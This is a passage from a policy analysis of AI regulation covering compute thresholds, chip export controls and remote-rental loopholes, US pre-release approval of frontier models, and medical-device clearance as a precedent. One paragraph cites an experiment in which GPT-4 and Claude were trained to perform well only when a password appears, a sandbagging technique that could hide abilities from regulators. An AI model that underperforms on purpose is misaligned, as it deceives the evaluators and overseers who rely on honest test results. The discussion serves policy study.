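*Governing the AI transition* (Brookings, 2026) reports that by the Act's thirtieth anniversary, in February 2026, members of Congress had introduced more than 300 bills on AI and state legislators about 1,200. Several people who had run or fought the telephone rules offered advice on what to do next.

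Hundt wants a bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Commission with powers set by statute, modelled partly on the FCC of the 1990s. His nine reasons include manipulation, engineered viruses, lost jobs, a possible investment bust, electricity for data centres, and competition with China. He draws confidence from the FCC's record. It finished the Act's rulemakings by May 1997, nearly all its votes were unanimous, and a charge on telephone bills paid to connect almost every classroom to the internet. He also admits that the government did not foresee what would follow from shielding online platforms from lawsuits over their users' posts, or how concentrated those markets would become, and that it did too little to moderate the boom.

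Hundt leaves the leasing rules off his list of mistakes. He writes that the Supreme Court vindicated the FCC, which is half right. In 1999 the Court upheld the agency's authority over pricing but threw out its list of parts to be leased. Nuechterlein and Shelanski are more critical of the rules, though both worked at the FCC around 2000. Shelanski was its chief economist, and Hundt names Nuechterlein among the staff he admires. Nuechterlein and Shelanski conclude that the rules brought high costs and little competition, partly because an entrant could make money without innovating. A talented and hard-working staff is therefore not enough to prevent a badly designed rule.

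In the Brookings article, Tom Wheeler, a later chairman of the FCC, instead proposes regulating how dominant companies behave, not the technology itself. He would first make computing power, models and distribution available to everyone on fair and non-discriminatory terms, subject to national security and safety. Safety testing, audits and antitrust enforcement would come second because, he argues, nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. An expert agency would oversee both steps.

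Wheeler's first step is the closest of these proposals to the 1996 leasing rules, and it has the same problem, because the agency would have to set a price for "fair" terms and he does not say how. His argument about the order of the steps is also weak. Evaluators need access to a model to test it, but rivals don't need to be able to build products on it first. A government could require testing without requiring commercial access, which would avoid the pricing problem. Wheeler may still be right that control of chips and distribution will let a few companies shut out others, but that is an argument about competition and should be judged separately from safety.

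Jamison draws almost the opposite lesson from the same history. He argues that regulators cannot design competition in advance, because competition is how people find out what customers want, and that rules for fixed categories soon go out of date. He warns against regulating AI by type of model, by use or by industry, which would exclude most proposed approaches. The telephone evidence supports him better on competition policy than on safety, because customers can tell whether they like a product but cannot easily tell whether it endangers someone else. Telephone regulators were trying to lower prices and widen choice, and a customer's poor choice of telephone company did not harm other people.

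Jamison and Thierer also overstate how unregulated the internet's growth was. Dial-up providers depended on the FCC's decision to let them use local lines without paying per-minute charges, which restricted the Bells. Mobile companies depended on spectrum caps and a regulated connection fee. In both cases the government controlled what the incumbent could charge or buy and left the new service alone. Hundt is right that regulators helped, but they did best when they did not try to manage the result, as Jamison argues.

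Thierer gives the most specific advice. He blames Congress for giving the FCC broad, ambiguous powers and expecting it to give them up voluntarily. He cites a 1983 law that put the burden of proof on anyone opposing a new communications technology and gave the FCC a year to decide, and says the agency mostly ignored it. He wants to prevent the FCC from turning into a "Federal Artificial Intelligence Commission", and praises a 2005 bill that would have set deadlines for the agency's decisions and ended each new rule after five years unless the agency renewed it. Thierer offers these limits as an alternative to a powerful regulator, but Congress could write all of them into the law creating Hundt's commission. The 1996 Act required periodic reviews of the FCC's rules, but Thierer says the agency largely ignored that requirement. An expiry date is harder to ignore, because the rule lapses if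 the agency does nothing.

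## Computing thresholds and chip export limits

Telephone regulators got into trouble mostly over prices. The AI rules now in force rarely set prices. Instead they set thresholds, and a company's duties depend on which side of a threshold its model, product or chip falls. A company just above a threshold bears the rule's full burden, so it has a reason to move below, where it would bear none.

### Lines drawn in computation

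Three laws sort AI models by how much computation went into training them. The unit is the operation, a single addition or multiplication.

| Law | Line | Main duties above the line | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
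| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, and over $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as California | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | January 2027 |

The European threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale danger. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it. In California, state officials will review the definition every year from 2027 and recommend changes.

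The AI Act also regulates systems according to their use. Systems for hiring, marking exams or assessing creditworthiness are classed as high-risk, and the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must manage its risks, document it and allow for human oversight. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery.

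A company that changes somebody else's AI can take on the provider's duties. For high-risk systems, this happens when it makes a "substantial modification". Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. So a company could use nearly 10²⁵ operations to modify a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ without becoming the provider of the result.

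### A strong model below the line

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. It had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with 37 billion of the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, at work on each token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was roughly

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

or a third of the European line. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵, twice the line. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, V3 scored 88.5 per cent and GPT-4 scored 86.4. One exam does not settle which model is better, and the GPT-4 estimate is rough, but the true figure would have to be half the estimate to bring GPT-4 under the line.

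A company that spends nearly 10²⁵ operations modifying another company's model uses about three times the computation DeepSeek needed to train V3, which makes the modification rule look generous.

Training computation is a weak proxy for ability mainly because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds a year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations in one year would take about 2 × 10²⁴ two years later. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, in November 2026. Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question,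 which doesn't count as training.

A developer can also improve a model through distillation, which means training it on answers from a more capable one. Z.AI's next flagship is late partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, according to one of the newspaper's sources, which gives some sign of how much the technique helps. The AI Act's count includes the computation used to generate training data, but does not clearly include the computation that trained the more capable model, which is where the ability came from. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by including models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

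The argument for counting computation is that it is harder to manipulate than the alternatives. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, and its electricity and chip bills provide evidence of the amount. Regulators care about a model's abilities, but they can only measure those with tests, and a developer can choose which tests to run. A computation threshold is therefore a defensible way to decide which models to examine, provided that regulators can also select models below it, as the Commission can, but it is a poor way to decide which models are safe.

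### Avoidance that scholars predict

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, sort the ways in which a company could lawfully reduce its obligations under the AI Act into three tiers:

- **Scope.** The company gets its product outside the Act altogether, for instance by putting a person or some simple software between the AI and the customer and arguing that the result is not an "AI system".
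- **Exemptions.** The company claims the exemption for scientific research or for open-source release without giving researchers or the public much in return.
- **Categories.** The company accepts that the Act applies but aims for lighter treatment. It might present a teaching product as a general-purpose model that schools happen to use, keep its training computation under 10²⁵, or change a purchased system just little enough to avoid becoming its provider.

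Almost all of this is prediction. Yew and colleagues found little recorded avoidance of the Act by mid-2025, and they rely largely on examples from other fields, such as a 2001 Chrysler model designed to count as a light truck under American environmental rules, and Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under a research exemption. In AI, some developers call a model open source while withholding parts of it, and companies already sell general-purpose models to schools, but nobody has shown that they do so because of the Act.

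Yew and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4 and Claude so that a password in the prompt controlled how well the model did on a test. A developer could use this to hide a model's abilities from a regulator. But that would resemble Volkswagen's devices for cheating emissions tests, which were illegal, so it fits badly in a list of lawful strategies.

Courts may reject some of the other workarounds. The EU AI Act covers foreign systems when the provider intends people in the EU to use their output, so using a human intermediary in another country looks like a weak defence. Google made a similar argument when it claimed that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because the processing happened on remote servers. The judge let the case proceed because Illinois residents had taken and uploaded the photographs in Illinois.

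Yew and colleagues include only strategies that they consider economically rational, but they do not estimate the profit from any of them. They cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 per cent to development costs. For a start-up whose product cost €2.4 million to develop, both figures come to about €400,000, and a saving of that size justifies some legal work to avoid the rules. For a developer that spends €100 million on a model, €400,000 is 0.4 per cent of its spending, and a weaker model would cost it far more in lost sales. The leading developers' largest training runs are also far above 10²⁵ operations. The companies most likely to reduce a model's training compute to stay under the threshold are those with modest revenue whose models would otherwise slightly exceed it, and they are probably not the ones that worried legislators most.

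### Chips made to fit the limit

American limits on chip exports have a longer record, and avoidance of them is well documented. In October 2022 the US government blocked sales to China of chips with both high processing speed and a fast interconnect, the link through which chips exchange data. *Loopholes Help Chinese Companies Get US Chips* reports that the ban mainly affected Nvidia's A100 and that rumours of it had given companies time to stockpile.

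Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the American export limit of 600. It modified its next chip, the H100, in much the same way to make the H800. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model that stayed under the European computing threshold.

In October 2023 the government replaced the interconnect test with limits on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, and on TPP per unit of chip area. The A800 and H800 exceeded the new limits. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, just below the threshold of 2,400.

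Nvidia's customers lost much more performance with the second redesign than with the first. The H800 could do nearly everything the H100 could, but the H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, which makes it a poor chip for training. Keeping good training chips out of China was a large part of the rule's purpose. The H20 was still a strong chip for running finished models, because it moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100. In the profit condition, the 2023 threshold raised *c*, the cost of getting round it.

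In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, and in August it agreed to let sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. The Bell companies had likewise made concessions to enter the long-distance market.

### Renting what China could not buy

The limits applied to shipping chips, so Chinese companies could still use the chips remotely. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that both American companies were offering Chinese customers access to Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Gardizy found in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had used a similar gap to access chips inside the United States.

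The practice grew quickly. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate that computing rented abroad makes up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026, and that two-thirds of the rented computing comes from Southeast Asia. Grey-market prices indicate roughly what the gap was worth. An Nvidia B300 server, which usually has eight chips, costs up to $3.4 million in Shenzhen, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). At late-November prices, that sum would rent eight B300 chips abroad for nearly seven years.

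Sources differ on whether this was arbitrage or evasion. Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* describes leasing from foreign-owned data centres as legal. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance* quotes Nvidia as saying that the rules allowed such data centres "by design". BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, calls the arrangements a way to circumvent existing restrictions.

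Officials and legislators knew about a gap in chip export limits that allows arbitrage, and left it open. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. The House has passed a bill to extend controls to remote access, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

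The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of the remote-access gap on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know gives "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The law firm also notes that the government makes contestable claims in the rule about whether the earlier rentals were legal.

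"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 was 2.7 times that size. A Chinese company could still train a model like V3 just under the threshold, in about five months instead of two, if it were the data centre's only Chinese customer. It could rent from several data centres at once, but the rule counts them together if their networks let them share work, so it could not easily combine them for one large training run. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

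The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) mentions another exemption, for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This could be the next gap, because chips that rank videos can usually train language models too, so enforcing the exemption depends on knowing what a customer is running.

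### Would the data centres survive?

The new rule is nearly the survival test for the Asian data centres, because it closed the gap abruptly while demand for computing remained strong. According to the index Stan reports, the rental price of a B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, but it had been $4.55 a year earlier. Data centres in the region are now offering American and European customers the capacity they had meant for Chinese ones.

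These prices suggest that most of the value lies in the chips, whoever rents them. An operator that gets 45 per cent of its revenue from Chinese customers would lose about 3 per cent of its revenue if it re-let all of that capacity at 7 per cent less, and about 24 per cent if it re-let only half at that price. A telephone company on the leased platform had no similar fallback, because it owned no network that anyone else would rent.

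It is too early to be confident about this. The index comes from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity, and its chief executive expects prices to keep falling. Many Chinese tenants have not left yet. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) describes how some tried to rent more just before the rule. That may have held prices up for a while.

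Chinese-linked operators are in the worst position, because their main tenants need licences and they cannot use the exemption for American companies. The two biggest, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35 per cent of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators. Garcia Herrero estimates that Chinese owners or tenants account for 32 per cent of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, or 63 per cent if every unknown tenant is Chinese. A property consultant quoted by Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, expects projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers to have trouble raising money. Another source, a former manager of a Malaysian project, thinks up to half of the future capacity that operators in Southeast Asia have signed for may never be built.

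The Singapore company Megaspeed looks most like a firm built on the gap in the rules. It took its present name in March 2023, five months after the first chip limits, and became an Nvidia partner that November. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), an Alibaba subsidiary prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing in Southeast Asia. The US put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November, citing a risk that it would divert chips. Megaspeed says its business was lawful, and no authority has found that it broke the rules. What happens to it now will be weak evidence for the survival test, because a blacklisted company loses its suppliers as well as its Chinese customers.

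The licences for the five countries cause a similar difficulty. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia has told local partners of a temporary halt in shipments. A data centre with no Chinese customers could now fail because it cannot get chips, so its failure would not show that it was an arbitrageur.

The gap mattered more for the Chinese developers. The Business Times' sources say that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Chinese chips are not yet a substitute. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of two leading ones at 55 to 75 per cent below the H100's.

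### Countries that use the gap

Governments profit from regulatory gaps too. Data centres and cloud computing brought Malaysia 123.5 billion ringgit of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of its total. Some of that came because Chinese companies could use chips there that they could not import, so Malaysia had little reason to close the gap itself. It has now told data centres not to serve the companies on the American blacklist. That choice may have been easier because the US was Malaysia's largest foreign investor over those nine months, with about 60 billion ringgit against about 38 billion from China.

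In *AI regulation*, Lancieri expects governments and companies to face a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Under fragmentation, each country enforces its own rules at the border or abroad, and the market splits. Lancieri thinks this trade-off may lead countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules in clubs, while conflicting interests will push others towards isolation.

The chip controls fit this account fairly well, except that the United States is forming its club partly through threats. The Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that penalties could include import restrictions. China can retaliate through its dominance of rare earths, and the two countries' trade truce ends on 10 January. The AI Act avoids some of this conflict because it applies to what companies sell or use in Europe. A developer can escape it by giving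 up European customers, though few large developers will want to.

### The telephone list applied to lines

Telephone rules did the clearest damage by setting prices that differed from costs and by letting firms draw income from their rivals. The model thresholds and chip limits do neither. A developer that keeps a model under 10²⁵ operations saves some compliance work but isn't paid for it, which makes a rush of new firms living off the thresholds unlikely. The chip limits did attract large-scale investment, because they left Chinese customers with money and few places to spend it. The investors mostly bought hardware that other customers also want.

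Computing thresholds and chip export limits share a weakness, which is that they define categories by a particular technology. The government had to replace the interconnect limit after a year, and the 10²⁵ threshold already separates some models that perform alike. The government bargained over permission to export chips in the H20 deal, and the new licences for data centres create more opportunities for such bargaining. The three laws on AI models do not require permission to release a model, so there is less to bargain over.

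The chip controls have also been unstable, as the telephone rules were. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for 18 months after the government said it would not enforce it, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which parts still applied. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the replacement rule, which is open for public comment until 19 January 2027.

A computing threshold or chip limit based on today's technology needs frequent revision, and each revision can strand investments that were lawful when companies made them. In Europe, the threshold creates a presumption that the Commission can override for a particular model. This reduces the need for revision but leaves developers below the threshold less certain about their duties. With a published review schedule, as in California, companies at least know when to expect a change, whereas American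 chip companies and their customers have had to guess.

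## Government approval before an AI model is released

None of the European, Californian and New York laws on AI models requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model. In 2026 the American government nevertheless began to control the release of some models, though no law clearly gave it that power. The head of one leading developer asked Congress to pass such a law.

### From a voluntary order to a withdrawn model

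In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, three agencies, including the National Security Agency, had 60 days to build a classified test of how well models can hack and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* says that a developer may ask whether an unreleased model counts as a covered frontier model.

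A participating developer gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under a clause in the signed order, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

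Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the Fable measure as a ban on use by foreigners. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, and a company with a public product rarely knows its users' nationality. This is presumably why Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone. The models became available again on 1 July.

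OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models for 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners, and it told officials who the partners were. On 8 July the administration agreed to a broad launch. The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the administration declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The framework was still secret in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

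Conner wrote both of those analyses, so they count as one opinion, from a think tank close to the Democrats. But Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of politics, also calls the programme involuntary preapproval. The description is fair for the two June releases, but those decisions came before the framework existed, so they show what officials did without agreed criteria. It is not known what officials have done with the secret criteria since August.

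The motive is also uncertain. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that the administration was pursuing its feud with Anthropic, which had insisted on limits to the military use of Claude. The Center for American Progress has the same worry but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Pure retaliation seems a little less likely because the models came back after 19 days and the government also held up OpenAI, with which it had better relations.

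### What buys a quick yes

Delay is expensive, so developers will spend money to shorten it. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $47 billion in May and $65 billion in August. If a developer earns $50 billion a year and a tenth of its sales (an invented share) depend on having its newest model on the market, each day of waiting costs it about $14 million, and a week costs $96 million. In the profit condition, *g* is the value of a day and *q* is the number of days saved. Nobody outside can read the criteria, so what follows about how to save days is inference.

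Contacts with officials probably help companies. OpenAI briefed officials before its launch and waited 12 days for a full release, while Anthropic lost 19 days with a product that customers were already using. Two cases are too few to show whether OpenAI benefited from knowing officials or from consulting them first, which a regulator should want to reward. Secrecy is a clearer problem. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reports the objection that most laboratory staff have no security clearance and so cannot learn how the system works. A company with cleared staff and regular meetings will gradually learn what officials care about, which gives it an advantage over newcomers.

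A developer could also hand over an early version and keep improving the model while officials examine it, so that it loses no time during the 30 days. Lawyers already advise developers to consider allowing for the window in their release plans, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Submitting an early version is just good planning if the later changes are small, but if they are large, the government has tested a different product from the one the public gets.

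One advantage of a secret threshold is that developers can't design a model to fall just below it as precisely as they could with a public one. Nvidia could design the H20 chip to fall just under the export limit because that limit was public. The right to ask whether a model qualifies weakens this protection, because each answer reveals something about the threshold. A developer that ranked 100 versions of a model by its own hacking tests could in principle find the cut-off with seven questions, by halving the range each time. Officials would surely notice before the seventh, but a large developer releases several models a year and will learn something from each.

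Evidence of safety may matter less than any of these. The classified test measures how well a model can hack, so a strong model with excellent safeguards may get a worse result than a weak one. Officials might give credit for safeguards at a later stage, but a developer cannot know how much. The developer therefore cannot predict how a month of extra safety work will affect the release date, but can be fairly sure that a good relationship with the officials will not delay it.

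The government can also ask for things unrelated to safety, as state commissions asked the Bell companies for lower rents before supporting their entry into long distance. Conner imagines officials demanding changes to a model's political content, or early access for one party's national committee but not the other's. He offers no evidence that either has happened. The risk comes from combining secrecy with discretion, so it would exist even under an honest administration, though there would be less reason to expect abuse. Unclear rules also cause problems for companies, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry would now prefer the kind of regulation they had under President Biden.

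### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to replace this with a statute. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable and sets out five principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter by a former Goldman Sachs analyst, gives much of the detail:

- Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, since a model can be stolen or go wrong before anyone sells it.
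- Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers in biology, cyberattacks, loss of human control and national security. The government could block a release or an internal training run, but only through a defined process.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access like an employee's.
- A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with ever less human guidance.
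- An agency would hold back any model that reached a given level of ability without matching safeguards.

In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computation that companies use for research. He now prefers thresholds based on ability because they reward a developer for making its models safer, whereas a limit on computation would only slow it down. This is a better incentive in theory, but the difficulty then lies in measuring ability and safeguards.

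Anthropic's earlier drafts were more exact about the law's scope. In June the company proposed mandatory testing for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on research (Quartz, 2026). A draft bill that leaked in October would have let the government block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A high threshold limits arbitrary decisions, but it also makes a block depend on a forecast of harm, which developers are well placed to dispute because they have most of the data and many of the experts.

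Conner's own proposal would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. Amodei's scheme would need the same checks, whether an existing agency or a commission like Hundt's ran it.

Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day version of the wait and has delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is substantial when American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". By that standard, a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would be a heavy burden. Anthropic accepts only two weeks until the law also binds its rivals.

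### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In August he had compared such an agency to the DMV, the state offices where American drivers queue for licences, and predicted that American models would wait in line while China's did not.

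A fixed approval cost takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. A hypothetical cost of $20 million a year would be 0.03 per cent of revenue for a company earning $65 billion and 40 per cent for one earning $50 million. If every company had to pay, the small one would close or sell itself to the large one.

Amodei answers that his company tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and exempt the small ones. Under the June thresholds, the company earning $50 million would be exempt, and so would a business adapting a small model for its own use. Sacks's objection is therefore largely wrong about that version, though it may be partly right in practice. A writer in Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether revenue thresholds free them from the burden, perhaps because large customers ask their suppliers for the same paperwork whatever the law requires.

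Safety advocates make the opposite complaint, that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their guardrails. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's answer, because every exemption that protects small companies from large ones also creates a way for a capable model to escape the rule. A company with $400 million in revenue and $900 million in research spending would fall outside the June thresholds however powerful its model was.

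Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he concedes that chains find compliance easier. The comparison is weak because a kitchen inspection costs little and opening a restaurant does not take billions of dollars. It is still a counterexample to the more general claim that safety rules end competition.

The writer Dave Karpf distrusts Amodei for another reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all and observes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race it wants to slow. The November proposal partly addresses this concern by giving the decisions to an agency.

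The waiting period is the best test of the charge of regulatory capture because it appears to hurt the leader most, but whether it does depends on which models must wait. Suppose the wait is 75 days and a rival is 60 days behind. If every developer must wait after reaching a given ability, the leader can use its model on day 75 and the rival on day 135, so the leader keeps its whole lead and the rule protects incumbents. If only a model that advances the frontier triggers the wait, as in Anthropic's voluntary version, the rival reaches the same ability on day 60, has no reason to wait, and starts using its model 15 days before the leader. This second design hurts incumbents. It would slow the race, but it would also reward companies for following closely and letting somebody else trigger the rule.

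Capture and arbitrage call for different precautions because they favour different firms. Large incumbents benefit from capture because they can afford the approval process, lend the agency experts and help write its tests. Arbitrage favours nimble entrants, which can restructure their business to avoid a rule faster than the agency can revise it. The judgements below are inferences from the financial incentives each design creates, with the telephone and chip rules as a rough guide.

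| Design | Capture by incumbents | Arbitrage by entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case consent on secret criteria, as in 2026 | High: regular applicants learn what officials want | Low: outsiders cannot aim at a hidden line |
| Published tests for every developer | High: costs are fixed and incumbents know the tests best | Moderate: a developer can train a model to pass |
| Published tests, with small developers exempt | Lower, though incumbents still help to write the tests | High: capable models can come from below the line |
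| Quick clearance for a model similar to an approved one | Moderate: incumbents own the approved models | High: followers can advance in small steps |

Nobody has explicitly proposed the last design for AI, but a busy agency could easily drift into it. The United States uses this design to clear most of the medical devices it reviews, so there is half a century of evidence about how it works.

### Medical devices cleared by comparison

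Since 1976, makers of new high-risk medical devices have normally had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the devices are safe and work. Most other makers that need clearance use a shorter route, called 510(k), in which they have to show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market. That earlier device may have been cleared the same way, and the oldest devices in the chain were on sale before 1976, when the FDA did not require proof of their safety.

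The full route costs much more than the short one. In a 2010 survey by Josh Makower and colleagues, companies reported spending about $24 million on FDA requirements for a device on the short route and $75 million on the full route. Industry groups supported the survey and companies reported their own costs, so the figures are probably high. But the Supreme Court, in a 1996 case about a pacemaker, cited an average of 1,200 hours for the FDA's full review and 20 for the short one.

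In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal hip joint made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, through the short route. Brent Ardaugh and colleagues later traced its ancestry in the *New England Journal of Medicine* through 95 earlier devices and more than five decades. Each step looked modest, but nobody had tested the final combination in a clinical trial before surgeons began to implant it. DePuy recalled the joint in 2010, when about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. A sister product with the same metal cup had gone through the full review, and the FDA had refused to approve it in 2009. The FDA thus reached different decisions on the same part depending on the category of the application, which is categorical arbitrage, and DePuy's choice of route was lawful.

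Statistics on the whole system are harder to interpret. Diana Zuckerman and colleagues examined the 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA considered most serious. They found that 80 involved devices from the short route, the 71 per cent that critics often quote, and 21 involved devices from the full route. However, GAO counted about 12,000 clearances on the short route between 2003 and 2007, and only about 170 approvals of new devices on the full route, or some 800 including approved changes to existing devices. On these numbers, which cover slightly different years, there were about 7 serious recalls per 1,000 clearances on the short route and at least 25 per 1,000 approvals on the full one. This does not show that the short route is safer, because the full route handles heart valves and similar devices, which are more dangerous when they fail. The figures do show that most cleared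 devices did not cause serious recalls, and that the damage came from a minority that the comparison with existing devices failed to catch.

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, concluded that the short route did not assess safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it. The FDA declined. The industry also opposed the change, and by then thousands of companies had products that depended on the route. This is a small example of how arbitrage can lead to capture.

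The economist Ariel Stern studied the FDA's full approval route and found that the first company with a new kind of high-risk device waited 34 per cent longer for approval than the companies that followed it. Small companies were less likely to be first. Stern also found that reviews were quicker after the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. These findings are some of the best evidence against the American practice of 2026, since they suggest that secret criteria make approval slower and harder on newcomers. However, they concern catheters and implants, which change much less from year to year than AI models do.

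For AI, the hip joint is the more worrying precedent. If developers must wait for approval only when a model is "much stronger", they have a reason to advance in small steps. Ten successive models, each 10 per cent better than the last on some measure, add up to one that is 2.6 times as good, though each step looks small. An agency can prevent this by measuring each new model's total change from one fixed reference.

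An agency that approved AI models would also have less chance than the FDA to correct a mistake afterwards. Surgeons' registries record repeat operations, which revealed the hip's failures, though five years late. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers within hours, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded. And the disasters that Amodei wants the law to prevent may happen only once, so the agency would have no failure rate to watch.

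## What happens when firms choose and pay their auditors

Few governments have the staff to test every factory or product, so many laws require the regulated company to hire a private auditor. The company chooses the auditor, pays it and can usually replace it the next year. An AI law that required outside evaluation would probably work the same way unless its drafters specified another arrangement. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says there is "a long history of audits acting as a form of regulatory arbitrage". The best evidence on the problem, and on how to fix it, comes from Indian textile mills.

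### Pollution audits in Gujarat

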